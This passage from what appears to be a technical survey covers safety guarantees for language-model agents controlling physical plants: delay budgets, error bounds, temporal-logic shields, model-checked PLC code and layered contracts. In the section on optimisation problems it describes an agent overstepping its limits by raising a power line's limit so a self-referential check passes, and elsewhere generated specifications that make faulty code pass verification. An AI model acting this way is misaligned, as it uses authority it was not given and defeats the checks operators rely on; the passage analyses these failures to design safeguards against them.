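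The fix is to bound V above and below in terms of the size of the plant and memory state alone, and to keep the gains and design variables in a bounded set, as in the first theorem. The same calculation then proves that the plant and memory state converge, but it doesn't show whether the gains do.

The delay term also needs repair, because V depends on the present state but a delayed controller reacts to an earlier one, which may be large even when the present state is close to zero. Eslami and Yu's separate result for switching with delay avoids this problem by using a function of the recent state history, and the repaired theorem can do the same. It must still assume that the memory converges, which is reasonable for a filter's internal state but not for a language model's growing log of past events.

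A more serious problem is that the decay rate of 0.609 doesn't come from the Lyapunov functions that are supposed to give ν = 2.2. It is an eigenvalue, the rate at which the slowest motion under one of the controllers dies out. Hespanha and Morse's construction gets both numbers from the same functions. Applied to the printed matrices with a decay rate of 0.6, it gives ν of about 85 and a required dwell time of 7.4 seconds, not 1.3.

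Calculation confirms that the published decay rate of 0.609 and the published value of 2.2 can't both be right. If the plant's delayed term is left out and the controllers switch every 1.5 seconds, the state grows by about 8 per cent every 3 seconds, although by the published numbers any dwell time above 1.30 seconds should be stable. With the delayed term included but the delay set to zero, the slowest motion under the second controller decays at a rate of only 0.10, so 0.609 also overstates the decay of the simulated plant.

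With ν = 85, the margin in the stable case becomes about −0.7, so the condition no longer guarantees stability, even though the simulated plant converged. Better-chosen functions might still guarantee it.

Eslami and Yu also report two different boundaries from their simulations without delay. The shortest stable dwell time is about 1.2 seconds in the text and about 1.35 in a figure caption, against a predicted 1.30. A boundary of 1.2 seconds would be consistent with a cautious condition. If the boundary is 1.35, the plant was unstable at some dwell times for which the condition is meant to guarantee stability. The form of the budget still holds despite these discrepancies, but its numbers only illustrate the arithmetic.

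### Where a slow language model can sit

Taken at face value, the budget allows a delay of at most 0.609/2.5, or 0.24 seconds, even if the agent never retunes or switches. The vision-language-action model π0.5 fits within that limit, taking 57 to 152 milliseconds to compute its actions, depending on the graphics card (*DEFLECT*, 2026). *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) measured the time from the latest observation to the next action on 74 robot tasks. The median was 0.11 seconds for π0.5 but 31.9 seconds for GPT-6 Astra, a general language model, which is about 130 times the limit.

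This limit is specific to this plant. If the plant's dynamics were 100 times slower, the limit would be 24 seconds. There is little evidence about such limits for real robots. *VLALagBench* (2026), a benchmark for the effect of delay on robots, notes that earlier work treated ten decisions a second as acceptable without testing how that rate affects success.

For a plant like Eslami and Yu's, then, a language model can't be in the path from sensors to commands, but it can still choose which controller runs, as long as that controller reads the sensors directly. Their delay budget doesn't distinguish these two arrangements because it adds all the delays in the system together. Vu and Morgansen, in *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays* (2009), treat old measurements and late switches separately.

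If the plant stays the same and every controller stabilises it, a late switch is just a switch at a later time. The average dwell time doesn't change, so the model's thinking time uses up none of the budget. The delay matters when the plant itself changes, for instance when the floor becomes wet and the old controller no longer suits it. Besides a minimum dwell time, Vu and Morgansen then require

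switching delay < τ(λ_s − λ)/(λ_s + λ_u)

Here τ is the average time between changes in the plant, λ_s is the decay rate with the right controller, λ_u is the growth rate with the wrong one, and λ is a smaller decay rate that the designer accepts. If λ_s and λ_u are equal and λ is a fifth of λ_s, the delay can be up to 40 per cent of τ. A model that takes 32 seconds to decide could then be used with a plant that changes on average no more than once every 80 seconds.

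### Treating wrong answers as disturbances

The budget limits how often an agent acts and how late, but not how wrong it is. *Large Language Models in the Loop* has a model for errors. The language model outputs a set of parameters θ, such as a target or a gain. A fast controller uses θ until the next answer arrives. Each answer is the ideal value plus an error:

θ = θ\* + δ, where the probability that |δ| > ε is at most b(ε)

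The function b describes how rare large errors are. If the fast controller's command changes by at most K|δ| when θ is off by δ, a hallucination that shifts θ by δ acts on the plant as a disturbance no larger than K|δ|. An input-to-state stable controller keeps the deviation bounded when the disturbance is bounded. The survey calls this a design template, not a theorem, because designers must still prove that each system's controller and errors meet the conditions.

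To apply the template to a target, suppose the language model chooses the cart's parking spot and the cart uses u = e − 2v. An error of δ metres in the spot then acts like a steady push of δ m/s². If the correct spot is 1 m from the wall, the cart is safe as long as the error stays below 1 m.

A low probability of error per call may not be enough. If 1 per cent of answers are wrong by more than 1 m towards the wall, and the model answers once a minute, about 14 answers a day could cause a crash. To keep the probability of such an answer below 1 per cent per day, the probability per call has to be below about 7 in a million. Showing this by testing would take around 430,000 calls with no such error, in situations like those the cart will meet.

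Errors in a gain are harder to treat as disturbances. If the model's damping value is off by δ, the command changes by δ times the speed, so the disturbance grows as the cart moves faster. A damping of −0.5 instead of 2, an error of only 2.5, makes the cart unstable. The error bound therefore has to keep θ within the range of settings already proved stable. A wrong choice of controller is even harder to treat as a disturbance, since there is no obvious distance between the right controller and the wrong one.

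### Has anyone measured the error?

The template requires a bounding function b that holds for the plant and prompts in question. According to the survey, no method currently provides one. A language model can assign wrong outputs as high a probability as correct ones, so its probabilities don't measure its error rate. The survey also found almost no Lyapunov or input-to-state stability analyses of control loops that contain language models.

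In *Numbers Beat Words*, Shu, Chen and Li (2026) used language models that run on a company's own computers to tune the controllers of four connected water tanks. They scored each result by combining tracking error with pump effort. Lower scores are better. Constant pump settings scored 22.7. A language model without information about the tanks did worse, at 29.7. When the prompt included measurements of how the tanks affect each other, the score fell to 16.9 and varied by only about 0.2 over ten runs.

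That small variation would be misleading as an error bound. It was small partly because a sample answer in the prompt hinted at the right structure. When Shu and colleagues neutralised the sample, the model no longer settled reliably on the same structure. After the same numerical refinement, a decades-old tuning method that needs one experiment on the plant reached a cost of 11.1, while the language model's proposal reached 12.0. The models were small enough to run on a workstation, so stronger ones may do better.

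*Learning to Probe LLM-Guided Controllers for Hallucinations via Conformally Regularized Prompt Sampling* (Wei, Ornik and Tsukamoto, 2026) studies an MPC controller in which a language model chooses the weights in the objective. It defines a "control-relevant hallucination" as an answer that is invalid or leads to poor performance. A separate predictor reads the prompt and estimates a performance score from 0 to 1 before the controller runs. Conformal prediction then uses the sizes of past errors to put an interval around the estimate that should contain the true score in a chosen share of cases. This can warn engineers about a bad prompt, but it doesn't limit how far the weights are from ideal, because many different weights can produce the same score.

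Until someone measures b, the only dependable bound comes from restricting the output. The earlier check accepts only parking spots 1 to 3 m from the wall, which limits the error to 2 m. The template then works without statistics about the model.

### Several agents and one budget

In a stack with several agents, one may retune the gains, another may supply the plan that causes the delay, and a third may choose the controller. Eslami and Yu point out that no single agent can then check the whole budget, because each has access only to its own term.

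With the same published numbers, if the tuning agent changes gains at a rate of 0.4, the planner adds 0.08 seconds of delay, and the supervisor switches every 4 seconds, the three terms are 0.320, 0.200 and 0.197. An agent that checks only its own term will find it well below the limit of 0.609, but the terms add up to 0.717, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The simplest solution is to give each agent a fixed share in advance. If each share is 0.2, the tuning rate can be at most 0.25 and the delay at most 0.08 seconds, and the dwell time must be at least 3.95 seconds. The agents don't need to communicate, but they can't pass on shares they don't use. Eslami and Yu suggest having a supervisor regulate all the agents, or having the agents agree on the shares while running. They leave the second idea to future work.

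Agents that control separate machines can also interfere through the network that connects them. *Large Language Models in the Loop* describes systems in which language models decide which robots exchange information. Suppose three robots agree on a meeting point by repeatedly moving towards each other. How fast they agree depends on the network's algebraic connectivity, which is 3 when all three pairs are linked. If one agent drops a link to save bandwidth, the connectivity falls to 1, and the robots still meet, but more slowly. If two agents each drop a different link at the same moment, one robot is cut off, the connectivity falls to 0, and the three may never meet.

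Each agent's decision would have been harmless by itself. The survey finds that researchers almost never certify this kind of collective behaviour, and it recommends safeguards for the whole network as well as a filter for each agent. For the three robots, a safeguard could allow only one link to be dropped at a time and block any drop that would disconnect a robot from the network.

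## Checking an agent's plans, code and constraints before execution

Nobody has measured a dependable error bound for a language model's answers. But many of those answers are symbolic, such as a plan, a program or an optimisation problem, so a separate tool can check them before they reach the plant, regardless of how the model produced them. The check is only as reliable as the requirement it tests against, and a language model often writes that requirement too.

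### One rule, two plans and a shield

Suppose an agent runs a small chemical plant under the rule "never open valve B until tank A is below 2 bar". Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about the order of events. It adds operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. If b stands for "valve B is open" and a for "tank A is below 2 bar", the rule becomes

¬b W a

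The symbol ¬ means "not". W is a weak form of "until", so valve B stays closed until the tank pressure drops below 2 bar, or forever if it never does.

A monitor can track this rule with three states: waiting, released and violated. It starts in "waiting". If the tank drops below 2 bar, it moves to "released", and if valve B opens before that, it moves to "violated". Suppose the tank starts at 5 bar and each venting step removes 2 bar. The monitor simulates two plans:

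- Vent, vent, open B. The pressure falls to 3 bar and then to 1 bar before the valve opens, so the plan passes.
- Vent, open B. The valve opens at 3 bar, so the monitor rejects the plan and can tell the agent which step broke the rule.

As with a Simplex monitor, the check needs to cover the states along the way as well as the end point. Zhang and colleagues, whose A-CPES framework classifies power-grid agents, predict that an agent's switching plan could break the grid's limits partway through even if the grid ends up within them.

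Shielding also removes actions that are harmless in themselves but make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose a "start batch" action makes valve B open automatically after two more steps. If the tank is at 5 bar, the agent has time to vent twice and reach 1 bar. At 7 bar, the lowest pressure it can reach before the valve opens is 3 bar, which is too high. The shield therefore blocks "start batch" at 6 bar or above while the monitor is still waiting.

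To find which actions to block, an algorithm pairs each state of a simplified plant with each state of the monitor. It marks the pairs in which the rule is already broken, then marks every pair from which every available action could lead to a marked pair, and repeats this second step until it finds no new pairs. The unmarked pairs are the discrete counterpart of a recoverable set. In *NL2RCtrl*, Bayat and Jungers (2026) call the corresponding set for general temporal-logic rules the winning set and synthesise controllers from it. A shield lets the agent take any action that keeps the system in this set, much as a safety filter does for continuous commands. Staying in the set is enough to satisfy "never" rules, but not rules that require something to happen eventually. If the rule also required the tank pressure to drop below 2 bar eventually, an agent could stay in the winning set forever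 by doing nothing and never satisfy the rule.

### Generated code and model checkers

A programmable logic controller runs in short cycles called scans, in which it reads the sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs. A model checker explores every possible sequence of inputs to a model of the program. It either proves that a temporal-logic property always holds or returns an input sequence that violates it.

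Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM4PLC*, combined this with a language model in four steps:

1. The language model writes a design and then the code.
2. A compiler checks the code. The model gets one error at a time to fix, because later errors may result from the first.
3. The language model translates the requirements into the model checker's input language.
4. The model checker looks for violations, and the language model revises the code. An engineer can step in at any point.

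The improvement they report, from 47 to 72 per cent, is in how often the code compiled, not how often it passed the model checker. *Agents4PLC* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) splits the work among several agents, one of which writes the properties if the user supplies none.

*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested such systems by running their programs against simulated factory equipment. The benchmark has 100 tasks and 473 cases, each of which is a task under one set of operating conditions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, writing code directly, completed 84 per cent of the easy cases and 25 per cent of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. On the hard motion-control tasks, 65 per cent of its runs broke a safety rule.

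Kim and colleagues then used GPT-5.5 as the model in four systems that generate and check code. Besides the two above, they adapted AutoPLC, which repairs code using compiler messages, and the system from *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which was built for industrial projects.

| System | Tasks that passed its own final check | Cases completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | No check | 61.1% |
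| LLM4PLC | 1 of 100 (model checker) | 57.9% |
| Agents4PLC | 11 of 100 (model checker) | 52.9% |
| AutoPLC | 94 of 100 (compiler) | 63.0% |
| SemaPLC | 89 of 100 (compiler and test runs) | 55.4% |

None of the systems clearly improved on the language model alone. Model checking mostly timed out, on 63 tasks for LLM4PLC and 69 for Agents4PLC. LLM4PLC's one success is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model checker examined a model that the language model had written from its plan, not one derived from the final code.

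The 11 programs that Agents4PLC verified completed 37 of 40 cases without a safety violation, compared with 148 of 354 for the programs that timed out. The higher rate looks encouraging for model checking, but the verified tasks may have been easier.

Tu and colleagues reported a much better result for their own system. Across seven language models, SemaPLC passed an average of 72.6 per cent of 117 tasks, compared with 63.9 per cent for Agents4PLC and 30.2 per cent for LLM4PLC. The tasks were self-contained programs, checked by a model checker without simulating a plant. A pass required only 80 per cent of a task's properties to hold, so a program could pass while violating a safety property. The model checker also returned no verdict on any of the 174 properties of programs with timers, which are common in factories. The two studies measure different things, and Kim and colleagues ran their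 own adaptations with limited budgets, so neither study shows which system would work best in a factory, although the test on simulated equipment is more relevant to an operator.

SemaPLC cancels all earlier verdicts whenever the code is edited, so the agent can't change a program that has passed without repeating the checks. This rule seems worth copying. In one refinery task, a controller had to use a setpoint of 500 at low flow and 2500 when a transmitter failed. The first version compiled but produced 2500 in a test run with low flow. After correcting the code, the agent had to repeat the compilation and the test runs.

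Compilation is weak evidence that a program behaves correctly. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared generated programs with reference programs after every scan. Across eight language models and four ways of using them, 84 per cent of the programs compiled and 72 per cent behaved correctly. Of 157 faulty programs it examined closely, 98 gave the right outputs on the final scan, so a test that checked only the final outputs would have passed them.

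### Controllers from matrix inequalities

For a linear plant, a language model doesn't have to write the controller at all. It can turn the request into numbers and leave the rest to a solver. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Natural Language to Certified H-infinity Controllers*, do this for plants of the form

x′ = Ax + Bu + Ew

where w is a disturbance and the command is u = Kx. The solver has to find K. The controlled plant settles at a rate of at least α if there is a positive definite matrix P (the matrix counterpart of a positive number) with

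(A + BK)P + P(A + BK)ᵀ + 2αP ≺ 0

The symbol ≺ 0 means that the matrix on the left is negative definite. K and P are both unknown and are multiplied together, which makes the inequality hard to solve. Substituting Y = KP removes the product:

AP + BY + (AP + BY)ᵀ + 2αP ≺ 0

This is a linear matrix inequality, which standard solvers handle reliably, and their solution gives K = YP⁻¹. A second linear matrix inequality limits γ, the plant's gain in response to disturbances. This gain is the "H-infinity" norm in the title.

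For example, suppose the plant is x′ = x + u + w, which is unstable without control, and the request is "settle within 3 seconds". The system sets α to 3.9/3 = 1.3, because a deviation that decays at this rate falls to about 2 per cent of its initial value (e^(−3.9)) in 3 seconds. The inequality then requires K below −2.3. With K = −2.4, the plant follows x′ = −1.4x + w, and a constant disturbance w shifts its equilibrium by 0.71w.

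Five agents share the work. One extracts the numbers from the request, one sets up and solves the inequalities, one tests the controller in 50 simulations, one revises the specification after a failure, and one writes the code. On 14 benchmark plants with two to four state variables, the system stabilised every plant and met its specifications within six rounds. Four standard methods stabilised 50 to 71 per cent. But 12 of the 14 plants are stable without any control, so a controller that did nothing would have scored 86 per cent. Because the standard methods did worse than that, which suggests a problem with how they were set up, the comparison is weak evidence of how good the agents are.

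The proof doesn't require trusting the language model, since anyone can check that K and P satisfy the inequality. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model similarly proposes a Lyapunov or barrier function, and proof tools check it. The language model's output still determines what is proved. If the request had been "settle quickly", an agent would have had to choose the 3-second settling time. In *AI Control Scientist* (2026), an agent also extracts the plant's equations from the text, so a misread number could produce a valid proof about the wrong plant.

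### A valid proof of the wrong requirement

One program that Agents4PLC wrote for PLCWorld passed its checks but failed on the simulated equipment. A gripper had to release a workpiece onto a receiver, and a sensor called X22 turned on once the receiver had the workpiece. The language model treated X22 as a signal that the receiver was ready, both in the code and in the properties used to check it, so the checks missed the mistake. The gripper waited for a signal that could only come after it let go, and it never moved. Kim and colleagues present this as one way verification can fail and don't estimate how common it is.

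Even a careful translator can get the valve rule wrong. Suppose a plan vents the tank to 1 bar, lets the pressure climb back to 3 bar and then opens valve B. It satisfies ¬b W a, because the tank was below 2 bar at one point. The person who wrote the rule may well have meant

always (¬b or a)

which allows the valve to be open only while the pressure is low. The plan breaks that version.

How often a language model mistranslates requirements depends heavily on the requirements, and the available figures are indirect. Engineers audited the 117 tasks that Tu and colleagues used and found faulty checks in 43 (37 per cent). The faults included wrong constants, contradictions and properties that are true of any program. They came from a published benchmark, so they don't measure how often a language model mistranslates, but they show how easily such errors go unnoticed. In PLCWorld, Agents4PLC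 also ended six of its 100 tasks with properties that held only vacuously, as a rule about an alarm does if the alarm can never go off.

Zheng and colleagues recommend checking a generated specification for syntax, consistent types, satisfiability (whether anything could meet it), traceability to the original requirements, and agreement with the system's observed behaviour. The mistaken X22 properties would probably have passed the first three checks. A reviewer might have caught the error by tracing the properties back to the sensor's description, and running the program on the simulated equipment did reveal it.

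Bayat and Jungers instead prompt the language model for the same translation many times. Their method groups formulas that mean the same thing, ranks the groups by how often they occur, and requires the controller to satisfy all of the top k groups. If the model translates the valve rule as ¬b W a in six of ten answers and as "always (¬b or a)" in the other four, a controller built with k = 1 might open the valve after the pressure has risen again. With k = 2, the controller satisfies both formulas, so it is right whichever one the user meant. A larger k protects against more translation errors, but the combined rule may be impossible to satisfy, in which case the method returns no controller.

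To choose k, engineers need n example requests with known correct formulas. They pick the smallest k for which

(number of examples with a wrongly issued controller + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

α is the acceptable risk, and an example counts as wrong if satisfying the combined rule doesn't guarantee satisfying the correct one. With 99 examples and a risk of 5 per cent, up to four may be wrong. At the same risk, the method always refuses if it has fewer than 19 examples. Combining answers doesn't help if the language model makes the same mistake in all of them, but examples with such mistakes count as wrong and make the method more likely to refuse.

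The guarantee covers new requests only if they resemble the examples. It limits the probability that the method issues a controller *and* that controller violates the intended rule. If the method issues a controller for only one request in ten, a 5 per cent limit would allow half of the issued controllers to be wrong. An operator therefore needs to know both the value of α and how often the method issues no controller.

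### Agents that change the optimisation problem

An agent can also start with the right requirement and change it later. Suppose a town needs 120 MW of electricity. The line that supplies it can carry 100 MW and a local generator can add 10 MW, so the optimisation problem has no solution. An agent with permission to reformulate problems might raise the line's limit to 110 MW. The solver then finds a schedule, and a checker that reads the limits from the revised problem confirms that the flow is within them, even though the schedule overloads the real line by 10 per cent.

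Zhang and colleagues say this sets language-model agents apart from ordinary reinforcement learning. A reinforcement-learning policy might also overload the line, but it can't change the limit, so the check would catch the overload. They describe an agent that relaxes a constraint as using authority nobody gave it.

Checking every schedule against the original limits, stored where the agent can't edit them, would catch the overload. But no schedule could pass, and the town would still have to decide what to give up. Zhang and colleagues propose making that decision in advance. Operators would authorise a family of problems the agent may pose and a set of relaxations it may use, and would set limits on the plant's path and on the agent's commitments to other parties. A separate layer would then check each *problem* before it reaches the solver and veto any outside the authorised set, which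 they describe as shielding raised by one level.

For the town, the operators might let the agent disconnect up to 5 MW of customers who have agreed to interruptions, but never let it change a line limit. The agent would need to disconnect 10 MW, so it would have to hand the decision to a person. If the authorised amount were 15 MW, it could act by itself. The approach depends on operators foreseeing which relaxations they will need, which may be hardest in rare emergencies, where problems become infeasible in unusual ways. Zhang and colleagues require evidence from rare conditions. For an agent that chooses relaxations, that evidence has to show that its choices reflect what matters physically.

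They present this failure, and the seven others in their framework, as falsifiable predictions rather than observations, because the few existing grid agents of this kind run only on simulators. They also haven't tested the remedy. The mechanism does exist in working software. When the matrix inequalities have no solution, an agent in the system built by Li and colleagues relaxes the specification, for instance by accepting a larger γ, and the system solves them again. This relaxation is intentional, and it loosens a performance requirement rather than a physical limit. But the final certificate covers the revised specification, so a user who reads only the certificate could miss that the controller falls short of the original request.

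## Joining the guarantees of separate layers

A plan that passes every check is safe only if the plant follows it. That depends on the layers below, which usually have proofs or tests of their own. Layers that are each correct can still crash the plant when combined, because each guarantee relies on assumptions about the other layers that may not hold.

### Two correct layers and a crash

Suppose the cart has a planner and a tracker that follows its plans. The planner treats the cart as a point whose speed can change instantly. It plans to approach the wall at 4 m/s and stop 1 m away, which is safe in its model. Engineers have proved that the tracker keeps the cart within 0.3 m of any plan that never brakes harder than 4 m/s². This plan requires an instant stop, so the proof doesn't apply. Even if the tracker brakes at the full 5 m/s² as soon as the plan stops, the cart needs 1.6 m to stop,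 so it hits the wall at about 2.4 m/s.

Neither layer contains a mistake, but they use different models of the plant, and nobody checked that the planner's output meets the tracker's assumption. If the planner also limits its braking to 4 m/s², it starts braking 3 m from the wall, and the cart ends up at least 0.7 m short of it.

Different update rates can cause the same kind of failure. Many planners compute each target as if the plant had already reached the previous one. Under the parking rule u = e − 2v, a cart at rest whose target moves by 1 m covers only 26 cm in the first second and takes 4.7 seconds to get within 5 cm. If the planner updates every second and the cart had to move 1 m to clear a forklift's path, the cart is still 74 cm short at the next update. Takayama, Iovine and colleagues (2026), in *Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement*, explicitly require the time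 between planner updates to be at least the settling time of the layer below. This condition is sufficient, but their simulations of a battery combined with a supercapacitor showed that it can be stricter than necessary.

Csomay-Shanklin gives a real example of a plan that did not account for the position of a robot's hips. AMBER, a two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane, quickly fell over when a simple feedback rule drove its joints along a precomputed walking pattern. No motor directly controls where the hips are relative to the feet, and the feedback rule did not respond to their position either. AMBER walked once the pattern advanced with hip position instead of time. The same type of rule took a four-legged robot up grassy slopes of 20° to 25°, because that robot is inherently more stable.

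### A tracking error bound of 0.3 m

The usual way to join a planner and a tracker is to agree on a tracking error bound. Let p be the planned position and x the actual one. The tracker guarantees that |x − p| never exceeds 0.3 m. The planner enlarges every obstacle by 0.3 m and keeps p out of the enlarged obstacles. At every moment,

distance from x to the obstacle ≥ distance from p to the obstacle − |x − p| ≥ 0.3 − 0.3 = 0

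so the plant never enters an obstacle. The argument needs nothing else about how either layer works, and engineers can replace one without touching the other as long as the bound and its conditions still hold.

Enlarging obstacles leaves less free space for planning. For a round robot 0.4 m wide, the planner has to enlarge them by 0.5 m, which closes a 0.9 m doorway that the robot would fit through with 0.25 m to spare on each side. With a bound of 0.2 m, the enlargement would be 0.4 m and the doorway would stay open.

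### Where the bound comes from

*FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) computes the bound by modeling tracking as a game. The tracking controller minimizes the gap between plant and plan, while an opponent that controls both the plan and the disturbances maximizes it. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability gives the largest gap the opponent can force. Because the game is defined by this gap rather than the plant's position on the map, one computation covers every plan the planner's model allows. As *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) explains, the bound includes the error that arises when the plant can't follow a plan exactly.

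For the cart, the game is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose the planner's point can move at up to 1.2 m/s in either direction and reverse instantly, and disturbances can reduce the cart's 5 m/s² of acceleration by 0.1 m/s². If the plan reverses while both are moving at 1.2 m/s, the cart has to change its velocity by 2.4 m/s to match. While it does, it moves 2.4²/(2 × 4.9) = 0.588 m relative to the plan. The best tracker therefore stays half that distance behind a steadily moving plan, so that a reversal leaves it half that distance away on the other side. The bound is 0.294 m for a cart that starts at rest on the plan, so a planner can safely use 0.3 m.

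The planner that caused the crash could thus keep its unrealistic model if it planned slower motion. But the bound grows with the square of the speed and would be about 3.3 m at 4 m/s.

In the 2017 demonstration, a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables followed a path in three dimensions. A later version, *FaSTrack* (2021), covers three simulated pairs of vehicle and planner, including a quadrotor with eight state variables paired with an MPC planner. The paper leaves open how to tell in advance which pairs will yield any bound.

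Tube MPC gets its bound from a feedback rule. Take the scalar plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, where the disturbance w is at most 0.15 in size. The planner computes a path z and commands v for the plant without disturbances, and the plant receives u = v − 0.7(x − z). The error e = x − z then follows

e⁺ = 0.5e + w

An error that starts at or below 0.3 stays there, since 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.3, so the planner tightens its limits on the state by 0.3. It must also reserve 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 of the command range for the feedback. If the plant accepts commands up to 1, the plan can use only 0.79.

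Approximate simulation allows the planner's model to have fewer variables than the plant. Engineers look for a function V(x, z) of the plant's state x and the model's state z that is never smaller than the squared distance between their positions. They also need a rule that converts the planner's commands into plant commands and keeps V from rising above a known level. The square root of that level bounds the distance between the two positions. V serves much the same purpose as a Lyapunov function and can be as hard to find. Takayama and colleagues point out that establishing such relations often requires an exhaustive reachability analysis.

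### When a learned tracker's bound holds only in some places

Suppose a neural network keeps a robot within 0.3 m of its planned path on a warehouse's flat floor, but the error can reach 0.8 m on a ramp that wasn't in its training data. If the planner assumes 0.3 m everywhere, it may plan a path 0.3 m from a shelf beside the ramp, and the robot can hit the shelf.

The planner has to treat the edge of the verified region like an obstacle and stay 0.3 m away from it, because the robot can be that far from the plan. If the ramp begins at the 10 m mark, the plan has to stop at 9.7 m. A plan that went to 9.9 m would stay off the ramp, but the robot could be at 10.2 m, where the bound no longer holds. With the margin, the proof holds because the robot can't reach the ramp without first missing the plan by more than 0.3 m on the flat floor, which the bound rules out.

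The planner could instead allow 0.8 m for every planned position beyond 9.7 m. But the robot may then be 0.8 m from its planned position when it leaves the ramp, and the smaller bound doesn't apply until the robot has caught up.

If nobody knows exactly where the bound holds, a monitor can switch to a braking backup when the error reaches 0.3 m. By the formula for the Simplex monitor, a cart moving at 1.2 m/s with checks every 0.1 s may travel another 0.43 m before it stops, so the planner would have to leave a margin of about 0.73 m.

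*Dynamic Tube MPC* (2024) uses a tracking-error bound that varies with the plan. A model trained on many parallel simulations predicts the error, and the planner keeps the whole predicted tube clear of obstacles. The planner can slow down where space is tight and speed up elsewhere. Including the recent history of the error made the predictions much more accurate. The tube is a learned prediction, so by itself it doesn't give the certainty of the game or the feedback rule.

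Csomay-Shanklin's 2025 thesis applies the planner-and-tracker method to ARCHER, a one-legged hopping robot. A graph search picks a route, an MPC planner turns it into a smooth curve, a policy chooses the angle at which the robot should land, and a fast loop rotates the body to that angle. To join two layers, every possible output of the upper one must satisfy the assumptions of the lower one. If all the layers meet their specifications and the graph search finds a route at the start, a theorem guarantees that the robot gets within a set distance of its goal without violating a constraint.

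The curves solve another problem caused by different rates. A planner that checks only its waypoints could miss a boundary crossing between them. A Bézier curve stays within the smallest convex region containing its control points, so if those few points lie inside a convex boundary, the whole curve does too.

The tracking layer has the weakest guarantee. Under its theorem, a bound exists for some set of reference paths, but the theorem doesn't give the size of the bound or the set. The proof also assumes that the learned policy was trained to zero loss, which real training only approaches. The evidence that the bound exists on the robot is measured tracking data. For the outdoor runs, Csomay-Shanklin replaced the trained policy with a linear rule.

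In the tests with an overhead camera, ARCHER replanned as people kicked obstacles around. The MPC planner ran 200 times a second, but the obstacle map updated only four times a second. An obstacle moving at 1 m/s travels 25 cm between updates, which would use up most of a 30 cm margin.

### Contracts

An assume-guarantee contract pairs an assumption A with a guarantee G. A component satisfies the contract if G holds whenever A does. For the cart's tracker, A could be "the planned speed never exceeds 1.2 m/s, the cart starts at rest on the planned path, and disturbances stay below 0.1 m/s²", and G could be "the tracking error never exceeds 0.3 m".

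Incer, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues (2024), in *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks*, give the two operations that engineers need:

- **Refinement.** A contract refines another if it accepts every situation that the other accepts and guarantees at least as much there. A tracker with a 0.2 m bound for plans up to 1.5 m/s refines the one above, so engineers can swap it in without repeating the proof for the whole system.
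- **Composition.** The combined guarantee is (A₁ → G₁) and (A₂ → G₂). The combined assumption is (A₁ and A₂), or (A₁ and not G₁), or (A₂ and not G₂). The last two cases cover a component that breaks its own contract, which correct components never do.

If the composition of the layers' contracts refines the contract for the whole system, any components that satisfy their own contracts will together satisfy the system's contract. Incer and colleagues tested this on a pendulum whose MPC planner and tracker ran on separate processors, each with its own clock. The layers' contracts can therefore include requirements such as how recent a measurement must be. The pendulum behaved as intended when the system met these requirements and failed when it didn't.

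Layers also represent the plant in different terms. A planner may use "room 12" where a tracker uses coordinates. *A Contract Theory for Layered Control Architectures* (2024) connects the contracts of such layers through a transducer, a function that translates one kind of signal into the other. Matni and colleagues leave model errors and noise out of their three-layer framework, and call accounting for them an important open problem.

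### When circular assumptions are sound

A planner that replans from the cart's current position assumes that the tracker has kept the cart close to the old plan, and the tracker assumes that the planner has produced a plan it can follow. Because each layer's assumption is the other's guarantee, both contracts hold even when neither layer meets its guarantee. In the composition formula, if A₁ = G₂ and A₂ = G₁, the combined assumption reduces to "G₁ or G₂", which must still be established some other way.

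Ordering the guarantees in time can remove the circularity. Suppose the planner's guarantee for the next second depends only on where the cart is now, and the tracker's guarantee for that second depends only on the plan it has just received. If the cart starts in the right place, the first plan is good, so the cart is in the right place a second later. The second plan is then good too, and so on. Takayama and colleagues prove their result by this kind of induction. Their planner reads the state at fixed times and holds its target constant in between, so neither layer needs the other's output at the same instant.

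The induction works for guarantees that something bad never happens, but it can fail for guarantees that something good eventually happens. For example, if two robots at a doorway each guarantee to go through after the other has gone, both can wait forever without breaking their contracts.

Takayama and colleagues therefore treat safety and reaching the goal differently. Their lower layer keeps the plant safe whatever target it receives, even if the planner stops updating. Reaching the goal also requires the planner and the tracker to meet each other's assumptions and the update interval to be long enough.

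The design also applies the safety filter to the tracker's target rather than to the cart's commands. A reference governor moves the target gradually and holds it back when necessary. The tracker is unchanged, so its proof still applies. If a filter overrode the cart's commands near the wall, the cart would stop while the plan continued, and the 0.3 m bound that the planner relies on would no longer hold.

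### Adding up probabilities

Many learned layers have a measured success rate but no proof. If three layers each work with probability 0.99, the chance that at least one fails is at most 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01, so all three work with probability at least 0.97. This holds however the failures are related. If the failures are independent, the exact probability is 0.99³ ≈ 0.9703, so for reliable layers the bound is only slightly lower than the exact value.

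A probability of 0.99 means little without the period it covers. A layer that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If it fails on average once in 10,000 decisions, the expected number of failures is 3.6 an hour, and if failures are independent, only about 3 per cent of hours would pass without a failure. Reducing the rate to one failure in 10,000 hours would require about 3 failures per billion decisions.

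Failures of learned components often aren't independent, because the same confusing scene can mislead a network many times in a row. If failures came in runs of 36, the expected number would still be 3.6 an hour, but a run would occur only once every ten hours on average. An operator therefore can't work out how often something goes wrong from the rate per decision alone.

The combined guarantee also depends on whether every layer has to work or one can catch another's mistakes. If a planner and its safety filter each fail in 1 per cent of missions, and a crash requires both to fail, there would be a crash in one mission in 10,000 when the failures are independent. If both fail for the same reason, such as a fault in a shared sensor, the crash rate could be one in 100.

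### Do language-model agents need three layers?

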